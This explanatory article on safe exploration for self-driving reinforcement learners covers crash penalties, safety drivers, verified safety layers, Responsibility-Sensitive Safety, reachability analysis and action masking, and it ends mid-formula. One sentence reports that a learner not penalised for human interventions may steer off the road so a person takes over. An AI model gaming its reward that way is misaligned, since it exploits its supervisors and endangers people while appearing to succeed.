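# Safe exploration in automated driving: restricting a learner to verified-safe actions and training it in simulation first

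## Why learning to drive by trial and error is dangerous

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn from its mistakes without letting those mistakes do serious harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. The problem arises in automated driving with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards and penalties that follow. Such programs have reached superhuman play at Go and chess, where a bad move at worst loses a game and the next game can start at once. A car that learns this way around other people can injure them when it makes a mistake.

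Engineers mainly counter this danger by letting only verified-safe actions reach the vehicle or by having the system make its mistakes in a simulator first. The early experiments on real cars relied on a third option, a human driver ready to take the controls.

### One lane change

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry and a gap is opening in the next lane. The state is all the information the system has about the situation, including the car's speed and position, the distance to the lorry, and the vehicles coming up alongside. An action is something the car can do next, such as steer or accelerate. After each action, the car is in a new state and the program receives a reward, which is a number set by the designers in advance. Progress adds a little to the reward, harsh braking reduces it, and a collision reduces it a great deal. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that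 chooses an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over the whole manoeuvre, so a policy can come to brake now to get a better gap later.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) uses a motorway merge as its test case, with the system making ten decisions a second. The approach and the merge together cover 400 metres at about 60 km/h, so the system makes about 250 decisions before the outcome is known.

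A policy that always takes the action with the best record so far will never discover a better one. If the first few attempts at staying behind a lorry go well, the car keeps staying behind the lorry. The learner therefore has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The simplest method, called epsilon-greedy, replaces the preferred action with a random one a small fraction of the time. If that fraction is 1% and the car makes ten decisions a second, it takes 360 random actions an hour, or one every ten seconds on average.

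Most of those 360 would have no noticeable effect, since a wrong steering command that lasts a tenth of a second hardly moves a car. But commands that short can't teach a learner to change lanes, so a useful trial has to last for seconds. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that exploration which follows one plan over a longer time may do more harm than random actions, because the learner can keep following a bad plan. One such plan would be to drift steadily into an occupied lane for four seconds.

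Unsafe exploration is harm that arises from the learning process itself, roughly as Raji and Dobbe (2024) define it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. Simulators give an idea of how much harm to expect. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained several standard algorithms from scratch in MetaDrive, a simulator of roads with traffic and obstacles, and counted collisions during training. PPO, a widely used algorithm, had about 45,000 collisions in a million steps and afterwards reached its destination in only 44% of runs on new roads. The best of the standard algorithms they tried reached its destination in 77% of runs, but still had about 7,400 collisions during training.

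### Why a crash penalty is not enough

The obvious way to teach a learner not to crash is to subtract a large penalty from its reward whenever it does. One difficulty is that the penalty changes the policy only after the learner has received it, so the learner must first crash, usually many times.

The size of the penalty needed to discourage accidents is another difficulty, which Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors analyse mathematically. If a run without an accident earns between −1 and 1, an accident earns −*r*, and accidents happen with probability *p*, then accidents contribute −*pr* to the average reward that the learner maximises. For example, a bold overtaking policy might earn 0.05 more per attempt than a cautious one by completing more overtakes, but crash once in 10,000 attempts. With a penalty of 100, crashes lower its average by only 0.01 per attempt, so it still scores higher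 than the cautious policy. The cautious policy scores higher only if the penalty is above 500. In general, *r* has to be much larger than 1/*p*, so a tolerable accident rate of one in a billion runs requires a penalty of more than a billion, while ordinary rewards are no larger than 1.

Accidents this rare, with penalties this large, make it very hard for the program to learn. It estimates from a sample of runs whether a change to the policy has raised the average reward, and the variance of the reward grows as *pr*², which is larger than *r*. Nearly every sample contains no accident, but when one does, the penalty of a billion outweighs everything else in it. On average the learner also needs 1/*p* runs to encounter one accident; at 25 seconds a run, a billion runs take almost 800 years. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the same problem in the data, where the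 vast majority of driving contributes almost nothing to the estimate and the few events that do contribute make it so noisy that it can mislead the learner. Penalising near misses as well helps somewhat, but they too are rare in ordinary traffic.

The learner gets less information from a crash penalty as crashes become rare, even though the remaining crashes still matter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the safety rules should be kept entirely outside the learning. In their design, the learned part sets goals (a target speed, a position in the lane, which vehicles to let through), and a conventional planner with no learned parts finds a path under fixed constraints on collisions and road edges.

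### Three strengths of protection

Researchers classify protections by the strength of their guarantees. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write each safety requirement as a function *c* of the state, the action and outside disturbances. The requirement holds when *c* ≤ 0. If a car changing lanes must keep at least 10 metres from the vehicle behind, *c* is 10 minus the gap in metres.

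A soft constraint only encourages *c* ≤ 0. Designers either allow violations and penalize them in the reward, as with the crash penalty, or cap the expected total of violations over a run. Nobody needs a model of the car or the traffic, because the learner discovers danger from experience. But this also makes learning risky. As Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, such methods leave every action available and can be unsafe in training, especially at the start. Even a correct penalty gives no guarantee in situations unlike those in training, and a learner can also settle on a policy that is safe but useless. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tried to reduce this conflict between safety and usefulness by giving the learner a model that predicts future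 violations. They found higher success and fewer violations on two large sets of recorded traffic, but the benefit depended on the learning algorithm and the dataset.

A probabilistic guarantee requires that *c* ≤ 0 hold with at least a stated probability at each step. This suits cases where no one can put a firm bound on sensor errors or the behaviour of other road users. However, a car takes so many steps that even a high probability per step can allow frequent violations. At ten decisions a second, 99% per step permits 360 violations an hour, and 99.9999% still permits one about every 28 hours.

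A hard guarantee requires *c* ≤ 0 at every step, both during and after training. Krasowski and colleagues argue that automated driving needs this guarantee because failures are disastrous. It requires a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real car and its surroundings. Even such a model cannot rule out every collision in traffic, because another driver can hit a stationary car from behind. Engineers therefore often weaken the requirement to "legal safety", which does not count a collision against the system if others made it unavoidable.

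### The remedies in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The simplest hard protection is a hand-coded override. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives the example of a learning robot helicopter that climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. The paper says such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Lane changes don't meet these conditions, because whether a gap is too small depends on what the surrounding drivers do next.

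For harder cases, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists six lines of research. One uses risk-sensitive criteria, which replace the average reward with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as worst-case performance. Another uses expert demonstrations to provide a starting policy, so the learner needs to explore only near that policy or not at all. A third moves the trials into simulation, although according to the paper some real exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation.

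The other three approaches supervise the trials. Bounded exploration lets the learner act freely within a region where even the worst action does limited or reversible harm, as with a drone high above the ground. Trusted policy oversight allows any action from which a known, reliable policy could still recover. Human oversight has a person check the risky actions, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that there may be too many to check, or they may come too fast. A car that makes ten decisions a second can't wait for a person to approve them, though a person can watch and intervene.

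### Learning under a safety driver

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a full-sized car by trial and error. They fitted a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg, with one forward-facing camera and had it learn to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The learner received the camera image, current speed and steering angle, and chose a steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was forward speed. A run ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h, so a policy earned more the further it got without help. For exploration, the researchers added random noise to the chosen actions. They had to tune this noise with the safety driver in mind, because wilder noise covered more situations but was harder for the driver to anticipate.

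The car completed the whole stretch without intervention after 11 runs, 195.5 metres of driving and 15 minutes. This version first compressed the camera image into a short summary. A version that worked from raw pixels took 35 runs and 37 minutes, and the driver still had to step in once. The task was not trivial, since going straight at constant speed would have needed 11 interventions.

The experiment was still small. The car had no traffic to deal with, and when another driver wanted to use the road, the team discarded the run and restored the earlier policy. They had already chosen the algorithm's settings in a simulator, a step they call essential. They also report the weakness that matters most for extending the method: as the policy improves, the human in the car intervenes less often and the training signal fades, which is another case of the curse of rarity.

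Wayve, the company Kendall co-founded, was more optimistic at the time. It suggested that a system with 95% of a human driver's quality could go on learning from safety drivers and might be superhuman "after a few months", as Smart Cities Dive reported. By December 2019, Wayve (2019) was instead describing work that relied on copying human driving. Others kept to the original idea. In the 2025 study from Tianjin University mentioned above, an uncrewed ground vehicle learned on campus roads with pedestrians, cyclists and cars for 100,000 decision steps, which took between two and three hours. Takeovers were frequent at first, fell, rose again when the researchers introduced more complex traffic, and had stopped by about step 80,000. In the researchers' simulator, the same method had 32 collisions in 50,000 steps, about one-seventieth of PPO's collision rate per step.

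Those figures make a fair case for human supervision, but the human drove for nearly 15,000 of the 50,000 simulator steps. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, treat human attention as scarce. They note that unless the learner is penalized for interventions, it may steer off the road so that the person takes over and drives well.

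Human supervisors also stop paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe conclude that a working means of intervention protects nobody if the organisation neglects it. Human supervision suits a short experiment at low speed, but it is a poor basis for the enormous number of trials needed to cover rare events.

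### The two countermeasures

A safety layer between the policy and the vehicle restricts the learner to a safe action set. It checks each proposed action against a formal definition of safety. If the action fails the check, the car carries out another verified action or a fail-safe manoeuvre prepared beforehand, such as braking in lane. The learner can explore freely among the verified actions without anyone having to react in time. This protection depends on the accuracy of the model used in the check. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, used a filter of this kind to refine a driving policy on an uncrewed ground vehicle, starting from 24 human demonstrations. By the end, the filter corrected 0.68% of actions on one of the training courses. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the vehicle moves nearly as the model predicts. A fixed controller built on the same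 constraints failed in 3 of 20 runs on an unfamiliar bend with two obstacles. The trials took place on obstacle courses, where conditions are very different from motorway traffic.

Training in simulation makes crashes harmless. A simulated car can collide 45,000 times using only some computing, and engineers can stage rare events as often as they need. *ExploreVLA* (2026) describes a policy that had learned by imitation and then, on test scenes, hit a vehicle, passed dangerously close to pedestrians and ran a stop sign. Reinforcement learning on a simulation benchmark corrected these failures. The method gives a bonus for novel manoeuvres, but only for those above a minimum driving score, and the choice of minimum was decisive. About 99% of the sampled manoeuvres scored above 0.6, so a minimum of 0.6 excluded almost none of them, while 0.9 began to separate safe novel manoeuvres from risky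 ones. Simulation cannot remove the simulation-to-road gap, because a policy may learn habits that work only because the simulated tyres, sensors or drivers differ from the real ones.

### Exploration and the errors of a finished policy

Suppose the car behind the lorry pulls out into a gap that is too small. The exploration rule may have tried the move even though the policy rated the gap poor. Or the policy may have wrongly rated the gap good, perhaps because it failed to detect a motorcycle. Switching exploration off prevents only the first kind of error. Kendall's team separated the two by having the software add noise and update the policy during training runs but not during test runs.

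The Tempe crash shows how easily unsafe exploration can be confused with other kinds of error. Raji and Dobbe discuss the crash as a case of unsafe exploration, since Uber was gathering data with an unfinished system on public roads. But the car was not exploring in the narrower technical sense. Its software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the kind of error a finished policy can also make. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise has separate headings for unsafe exploration and for systems that meet conditions unlike those they trained on.

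Both countermeasures apply to either kind of error. A safety layer checks an action the same way whether it came from random noise or from a confident mistake, and a simulator can test a finished policy as well as train a new one. A released policy needs stronger evidence of safety, though, because its errors continue for as long as people use the car, while developers can confine exploration to a test track and end it when they choose. Showing by road driving alone that a released policy's errors are rare enough would take an impractical number of miles.

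## Working out which actions are safe in traffic

A safety layer provides a proof that a proposed action is safe in the car's current situation, which is a different kind of evidence from miles driven.

Verifying the whole policy before the car drives is infeasible for road traffic, as Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers would have to determine every traffic situation that could occur, verify the policy in all of them, and start again after every update, and a learner updates its policy constantly. Checking actions online (while the car is driving) avoids both problems, because the check covers only the present situation and the actions available in it.

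### The safety function

The check relies on a safety function φ(*s*, *a*), which returns 1 if action *a* is verified as safe in state *s* and 0 otherwise. The safe action set for *s* contains every action for which φ returns 1.

In their survey of provably safe reinforcement learning, Krasowski and colleagues allow the function to reject a safe action but never to accept an unsafe one. An action with a result of 0 may therefore be safe, and the safe action set is usually smaller than the set of truly safe actions.

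Much of the difference between the actions that are safe and those the check accepts comes from approximation. Nobody can compute exactly where the surrounding vehicles could be in two seconds, so the check uses a simpler, larger region that contains all those positions. It therefore rejects actions that would take the car into parts of the region that no other vehicle could reach. The check also considers only a few ways to avoid a collision. If it considers braking but not swerving, it rejects every action after which only swerving would work.

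This caution can rule out too many actions. The method needs at least one safe action in every state the car can reach, and Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) note in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that maintaining this requires tight approximations. Krasowski warns that if safety is poorly defined, the only action that counts as safe may be a trivial one, such as standing still at an urban junction.

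### Why "no collision yet" is not enough

A car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards the end of a stationary queue, with no free lane beside it. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. It makes ten decisions a second and travels 3 metres between decisions at this speed. At 80 metres from the queue, it can keep its speed for one more step, because it can still stop from 77 metres. After a second step at the same speed, it is 74 metres away and can no longer stop in time, although it has not hit anything yet.

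A check that looked only for a collision in the next step would approve the same speed another 24 times. If the car brakes at 74 metres, it hits the queue at about 12 km/h, but waiting another half-second raises the impact speed to about 50 km/h.

At 74 metres the car is in an inevitable collision state, meaning it will collide whatever it does. To keep the car out of such states, the safety function may return 1 only if every state that could follow the action is free of collisions and has at least one verified action.

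We can prove by induction that this condition is enough. Suppose the car starts in a state with a verified action and takes it. By the condition, every state it could then be in is collision-free and has another verified action. The car takes that action, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. If the run has a fixed end, the last state only has to be collision-free.

Each verified action depends on a later one, so engineers end this chain with a set of states that they know to be safe indefinitely. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, call these states invariably safe. Examples include a car stopped on the hard shoulder and a car at a safe distance behind another. If a planned two-second motion ends in an invariably safe state, the safety guarantee continues beyond those two seconds.

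The check attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre to the proposed action and verifies the two as a single motion. The car then always has a verified way out, even if every later proposal fails the check. Showing that one way out exists is much easier than computing all the inevitable collision states in order to forbid them. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* that this computation becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows.

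The right fallback manoeuvre depends on the road. On a motorway, the lane-change system of Krasowski and colleagues falls back on a cruise controller that stays in lane and keeps a safe distance indefinitely. At a junction, braking can leave the car standing in the path of crossing traffic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff therefore consider two manoeuvres. The car either brakes fully to a standstill, or accelerates fully until it has left the junction and then brakes.

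### The safe following distance

When one car follows another, the condition comes down to a minimum gap. Let the rear car travel at speed *v* and the front car at speed *w*, and suppose that the front car suddenly brakes. The rear car covers *vt* during its reaction time *t* and another *v*²/(2*b*) while braking at the rate *b*. The front car, braking at the same rate, covers *w*²/(2*b*). The gap has to make up the difference:

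*d* = (*v*² − *w*²)/(2*b*) + *vt*

The lane-change study uses this formula with a braking rate of 11.5 m/s², based on common values for mid-size cars, and a reaction time of 0.32 seconds. A car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s then needs a gap of 21.6 metres. With a braking rate of 6 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, it needs 52.9 metres.

The smaller figure holds only if both cars can brake harder than 1 *g*, which requires very good tyres on a dry road. If both cars can brake at only 6 m/s² on a wet road, a car following at 21.6 metres would hit the one in front at a closing speed of about 25 km/h, even if it reacted within 0.32 seconds. The proof is still valid, but it assumes harder braking than the wet road allows.

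### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Real cars also differ in how well they brake, so Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses separate braking assumptions for the two cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours through road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles, and that engineers would have to repeat the test after any change to the planning software.

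RSS starts from the duty of care in law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It expresses this duty as five rules for drivers:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way when others fail to give it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The mathematical work lies in turning these rules into conditions that a computer can check. For the first rule, the minimum gap is

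*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *t* is the rear car's response time and *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. With *t* = 1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the car at 30 m/s covers 31 metres before it brakes and 128 metres while braking. The front car covers 39 metres before it stops. The required gap is therefore about 120 metres.

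Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| All values as above | 120 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s instead of 1 s | 87 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 103 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, instead of 4 | 77 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 11.5 m/s², instead of 8 | 132 m |
| No limit on the front car's braking | 159 m |

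The long response time allows for slow sensors and computers. The acceleration term lets the policy do almost anything, even speed up, until the response begins. A low value of *b* lets the car brake comfortably and still stop in time if its brakes or the road are mediocre. Assuming that the front car brakes no harder than *B* makes dense traffic possible, since otherwise the rear car would have to treat every moving car ahead as a stationary obstacle. But the front car's actual braking ability is unknown, and if it brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer holds. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors therefore want regulators to set the values.

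The proof depends on the rear car braking more gently than the front car, an assumption Hasuo (2022) calls crucial in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap only shrinks, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The formula covers both moments. If the rear car can brake harder, the gap may be smallest while both cars are still moving, and a different formula applies.

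A minimum gap alone does not keep a car safe, because other vehicles can reduce it. RSS therefore prescribes a "proper response". When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking at *b* or harder within its response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the rear car is stationary and the gap is too small, it may not start. A car that obeys these rules never hits the car in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than *B* or reverses. This follows by induction over time, because every dangerous period begins from a safe gap and the proper response prevents a collision during it.

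The rules also keep the calculation manageable with many vehicles nearby. The car works out its response to each vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only because RSS does not require a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. If it did, the car might have to brake for the vehicle in front and accelerate for the one behind, and the program would have to consider all the vehicles together.

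### Objections to RSS and its standing in standards

At 30 m/s, a gap of 120 metres is four seconds of driving, twice the gap recommended by the common two-second rule. In dense traffic another driver would soon move into it. The reply is that these parameters suit cars that react slowly and brake gently, while an automated car can react faster and brake harder. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the gap falls to 48 metres. This weakens the objection, but someone has to justify the assumed response time and braking. Allowing more kinds of escape can also shorten the gap. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) adds swerving to RSS, with its own safe distance.

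Coverage is a more serious problem. Hasuo explains that each RSS rule applies to one driving scenario and needs its own proof, and that the number of scenarios is huge. He answers that a partial set of rules still protects the car in the scenarios it covers, and that a proven rule remains valid as researchers add others. Both points are correct, but the car still has no guarantee in a scenario that nobody has analysed. RSS can also go wrong when engineers apply a rule in a different setting. Wang and Althoff say that an earlier learning system for junctions has no formal guarantee, because it relied on RSS and assumed that braking is always safe at junctions.

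*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS describes the motion of cars in equations but does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences systematically. The paper gives a version of RSS in deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions. Hand-written proofs can also contain mistakes. In *Minimum safe distance*, Braun (2018) corrected a small error that an engineer at a parts supplier had found in the original derivation of the RSS distance.

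If every road user followed its rules, RSS would rule out collisions altogether, which its inventors call "utopia", but most drivers have never heard of RSS. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends a variant of RSS to driver assistance, so that cars with human drivers would also brake early to keep a safe distance. Its guarantee also requires all road users to comply.

RSS has influenced standards but is not compulsory. In 2022 Hasuo wrote that people were advocating RSS in several standardisation efforts, and highlighted the work towards IEEE 2846. The IEEE, an engineering association, published that standard the same year. It sets out the assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must consider. It does not require developers to use RSS, and it leaves the parameter values open.

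### Predicting everything that others could do

The RSS formula for following a car only has to account for full braking by the car in front, which is always the worst case. Sideways movement has no single worst case, because a motion that is harmless if the neighbouring car swerves hard may be dangerous if it drifts slowly. Set-based prediction avoids searching for a worst case by computing the region that contains every permitted behaviour. It also works on any road layout the car has a map of, so engineers do not need a new formula for each scenario.

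The calculation starts with limits on what other road users can do. *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, by Althoff and Magdici, uses five. Tyres limit total acceleration, and engine power limits acceleration at higher speeds. The other three come mainly from traffic rules: vehicles do not exceed a set speed, do not reverse in a lane, and do not leave the road or cross lanes where this is forbidden. Engineers can set this speed above the official limit, since many people drive somewhat too fast.

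From these limits the program computes each road user's reachable set. If a car is moving at 25 m/s and can accelerate, brake or steer at up to 8 m/s², then after *t* seconds its centre lies within a circle centred 25*t* metres ahead of where it started, with a radius of ½ × 8 × *t*² metres. The radius is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. The program then computes a second region, which covers the positions the car could reach by following the lanes at the highest permitted acceleration and speed. Both regions contain every position the car could reach, so their overlap does too, and it is much smaller than either region. The program enlarges the result to allow for the vehicle's size and measurement errors.

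Small simplifications can invalidate the guarantee. An earlier version of the method assumed that a vehicle follows the centre of its lane, but a driver who cuts a corner gets further along the road in the same time. Althoff and Magdici replaced the centre line with a path that is at least as short as any a driver could take. They also compute the regions for whole time intervals, initially half a second long, because checks at single moments can miss a collision that happens in between. If the regions overlap during an interval, the program can halve the interval and check each half.

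Physically, a car in the next lane could be directly in front of the learner's car within about a second. If the check had to allow for this, hardly any motorway driving would pass. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) adds the rule that other vehicles must keep a safe distance when they merge in front of the learner's car or drive behind it. The program removes the area forbidden by this rule from the other vehicles' reachable sets. It must err towards removing too little, since removing too much would hide a real danger.

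Next, the program works out the path the car would follow if it took the proposed action, and attaches the fail-safe manoeuvre. In the lane-change study, a lane change takes two seconds, and the program adds full braking at the end of the planned path. The car never carries out this braking. The program includes it only to show that the path ends in a safe state.

The last step checks whether the area the car would occupy overlaps any region that anyone else could occupy during the same time interval. If there is no overlap, the motion is safe and becomes the new plan. Otherwise the car keeps to its previous plan, which has already passed the test and ends in a fail-safe manoeuvre. The calculation has to finish before the car reaches the point where the new plan would diverge from the old one. Althoff and Magdici report that the car rarely needs the fail-safe manoeuvre, because it usually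 finds a new safe plan in time.

For a lane change from behind a slow lorry, the safety check compares the whole manoeuvre with everything the lorry and the cars in the next lane could legally do during it. The area those vehicles could reach grows so fast that the check can cover only a few seconds. Longer plans, such as overtaking completely, have to rely on predictions of what others will probably do, and the car verifies and carries out these plans a piece at a time.

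*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) extended the method to road users hidden in areas that the sensors cannot cover. Koschi and Althoff place "phantom" vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians wherever real ones could emerge from behind an obstacle or beyond sensor range. An approaching phantom vehicle can have any speed from zero to the highest permitted. The program predicts its movements as it would those of a detected vehicle, so the car has to slow down before a blind junction.

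Drivers also break rules. *SPOT*, the CommonRoad prediction software from Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, stops applying an assumption to a road user as soon as it detects that the road user has violated it. If a car starts reversing on the road, for example, the program drops the assumption that this car only moves forwards. The reversing car's reachable set then grows, which leaves the learner's car less room. This adjustment may come too late if a driver swerves without warning.

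Comparisons with real traffic provide the evidence that the regions are large enough. Althoff and Magdici found no recorded behaviour outside their predicted regions, and Koschi and Althoff tried their prediction on a BMW 7 Series test car. Although such tests can reveal gaps in the model, passing them does not prove that it has none.

Speed was long an obstacle to online verification. Pek judged existing methods too slow for systems that revise their plans 20 times a second or more, and found that many had no alternative plan ready when a check failed. Koschi and Althoff's prediction method can keep up with 50 revisions a second. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of road users and time intervals, though a crowded junction still takes longer than an empty road. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a rough, cautious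 calculation and refine it while time remains. If the refinement stops early, the car has less freedom of movement, but the safety guarantee still holds.

### Other ways to compute safe actions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats driving as a game in which the car tries to stay as far as possible from a collision while everything outside its control works against it. The solution assigns each state the margin that the car can guarantee to keep from then on. If the margin is negative, the car cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision. The remaining states form the largest safe set that the model allows, so the check rejects few good actions.

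The standard method is hard to scale because it stores the numbers on a grid that covers all combinations of the variables. Two cars need about five variables, such as their relative position and heading and their two speeds. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid has about 300 million combinations. A third car adds four more variables, which raises the total to about two quadrillion. The method therefore suits two-vehicle encounters, which engineers can solve in advance, better than busy traffic.

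Control barrier functions need far less computing. Engineers choose a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. An action counts as safe if it does not make *h* fall too fast for its current value. Suppose *h* is the gap between two vehicles minus the minimum safe gap, and it may fall by at most half its current value per second. The gap may then shrink at up to 5 m/s when there are 10 metres to spare, at up to 1 m/s when there are 2 metres to spare, and not at all at the minimum. For many vehicle models, this condition is a simple inequality that a computer can solve at every step.

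The hard part is finding an *h* that, in every safe state, leaves the car an action that satisfies the inequality within the limits of its brakes and steering. Walter and colleagues describe this as difficult for complex systems, and uncertainty makes it harder. For motorway driving, Wang and Althoff compared barrier functions with reachability analysis, the general name for methods that compute reachable sets. They found reachability analysis better suited to longer planning horizons, and note that it works in any traffic situation, while engineers design barrier functions for particular cases. Both groups develop reachability methods, so a comparison by specialists in barrier functions would be a useful check.

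With theorem proving, most of the work happens before the car drives. Engineers write the vehicles' motion and the control rules in formal logic, and a program checks every step of a proof that no collision can follow. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) did this for RSS along the direction of travel, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The method then translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. If code translated from an unverified model leads to a collision in simulation, the collision reveals an error in the model.

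A finished proof covers every state and parameter value that meets its assumptions, and the car only has to evaluate a formula while driving. But people have to guide the proof, and each new kind of situation needs its own proof, so the lane-change study rejects theorem proving for online checks. Theorem proving is better suited to confirming the rules that such checks apply, especially short, general ones like the RSS distance.

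### What the guarantee depends on

All these methods prove safety only for the car's description of the scene, which can be wrong. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the car is certain to detect every other road user. If the sensors miss a motorcycle there, the program computes no reachable set for it and may approve a lane change into its path. Enlarging the regions allows for errors in a vehicle's position, but not for a vehicle that the sensors missed. As a remedy, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose having at least two independent sensing systems detect each object. Smaller errors also matter. With the RSS values used above, measuring the front car's speed as 27 m/s instead of 25 m/s makes the calculated gap 6.5 metres too short.

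The guarantee also depends on the model of motion, which has to cover all safety-relevant behaviour but need not be detailed. It can treat the car as a single point with limited acceleration, as long as the model's reachable set contains all the motions of the real car. Researchers call such a model conformant. To test conformance, they drive the real car, record its commands and path, and compute the model's reachable set for the same commands. If the real path leaves this set, the model is wrong and they have to allow for larger disturbances. If the set is much bigger than the recordings require, they can tighten it, which enlarges the safe action set. Wang and Althoff use a simplified model of this kind and say that engineers should check it against data from the real vehicle.

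The proof depends on conformance testing, which compares the model with recordings of real driving. A thousand recordings from dry roads provide little evidence about how the vehicle behaves on ice, with worn brakes or under a heavy load. The guarantee therefore covers only the conditions in which the model has been tested, and engineers have to repeat the tests when the vehicle changes.

The definition of "safe" also limits the guarantee. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot avoid a collision if they all close in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. Most researchers therefore settle for legal safety. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines this as never causing an accident, whatever others do within the traffic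 rules. Passive safety instead requires the car to be at rest when a collision happens. It does not depend on who is at fault, so a car that stops in a fast lane can satisfy it.

Legal safety does not cover collisions that rule-breakers cause. The urban study by Krasowski and colleagues excuses the learner from these collisions, which is reasonable for deciding liability, but they can still hurt the passengers. The fifth RSS rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another. When another driver's illegal behaviour leaves no verified motion, Wang and Althoff suggest using an emergency planner that reduces the harm of a collision. The car then acts without a guarantee until it reaches a state in which the safety function can return 1 again.

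## Keeping the learner within the safe actions

Once the check has established which actions are safe, the safety layer must restrict the policy to them. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this in their survey. Masking removes the unverified actions before the policy chooses. Replacement and projection let the policy propose any action and intervene only if it fails the check. Replacement then substitutes a safe action, while projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the proposed one. All three methods give the same guarantee, because no unverified action reaches the vehicle, but they differ in which actions the learner gets to try and therefore in how well it learns.

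### Masking

Suppose the car behind the lorry has three options. Its policy gives a probability of 0.5 to pulling out, 0.3 to staying at the lorry's speed and 0.2 to dropping back. If the check rejects pulling out, masking sets that probability to zero and divides the others by their sum:

π′(*a*|*s*) = φ(*s*, *a*) π(*a*|*s*) / Σ π(*b*|*s*)

Here π is the original policy, π′ is the masked one, and the sum runs over all verified actions *b*. The sum is 0.5, so the probabilities of the two remaining actions, staying and dropping back, become 0.6 and 0.4. Their ratio is still three to two.

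Masking also changes how some algorithms estimate future rewards. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a mask, it considers only the verified actions in that next state. If pulling out would have a value of 5 there but is not verified as safe, and staying has a value of 3, the learner uses 3 in its estimate.

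Masking requires checking every action before each decision, which is practical when there are only a few actions. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff use masking in their motorway lane-change system for this reason. If the check can verify only one or two actions in time, the learner has little to compare and cannot find the best action.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so no program can check every value. For this case Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the whole range of actions into the safe range:

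*a*′ = (*a* − *a*<sub>min</sub>) × (width of safe range / width of full range) + *s*<sub>min</sub>

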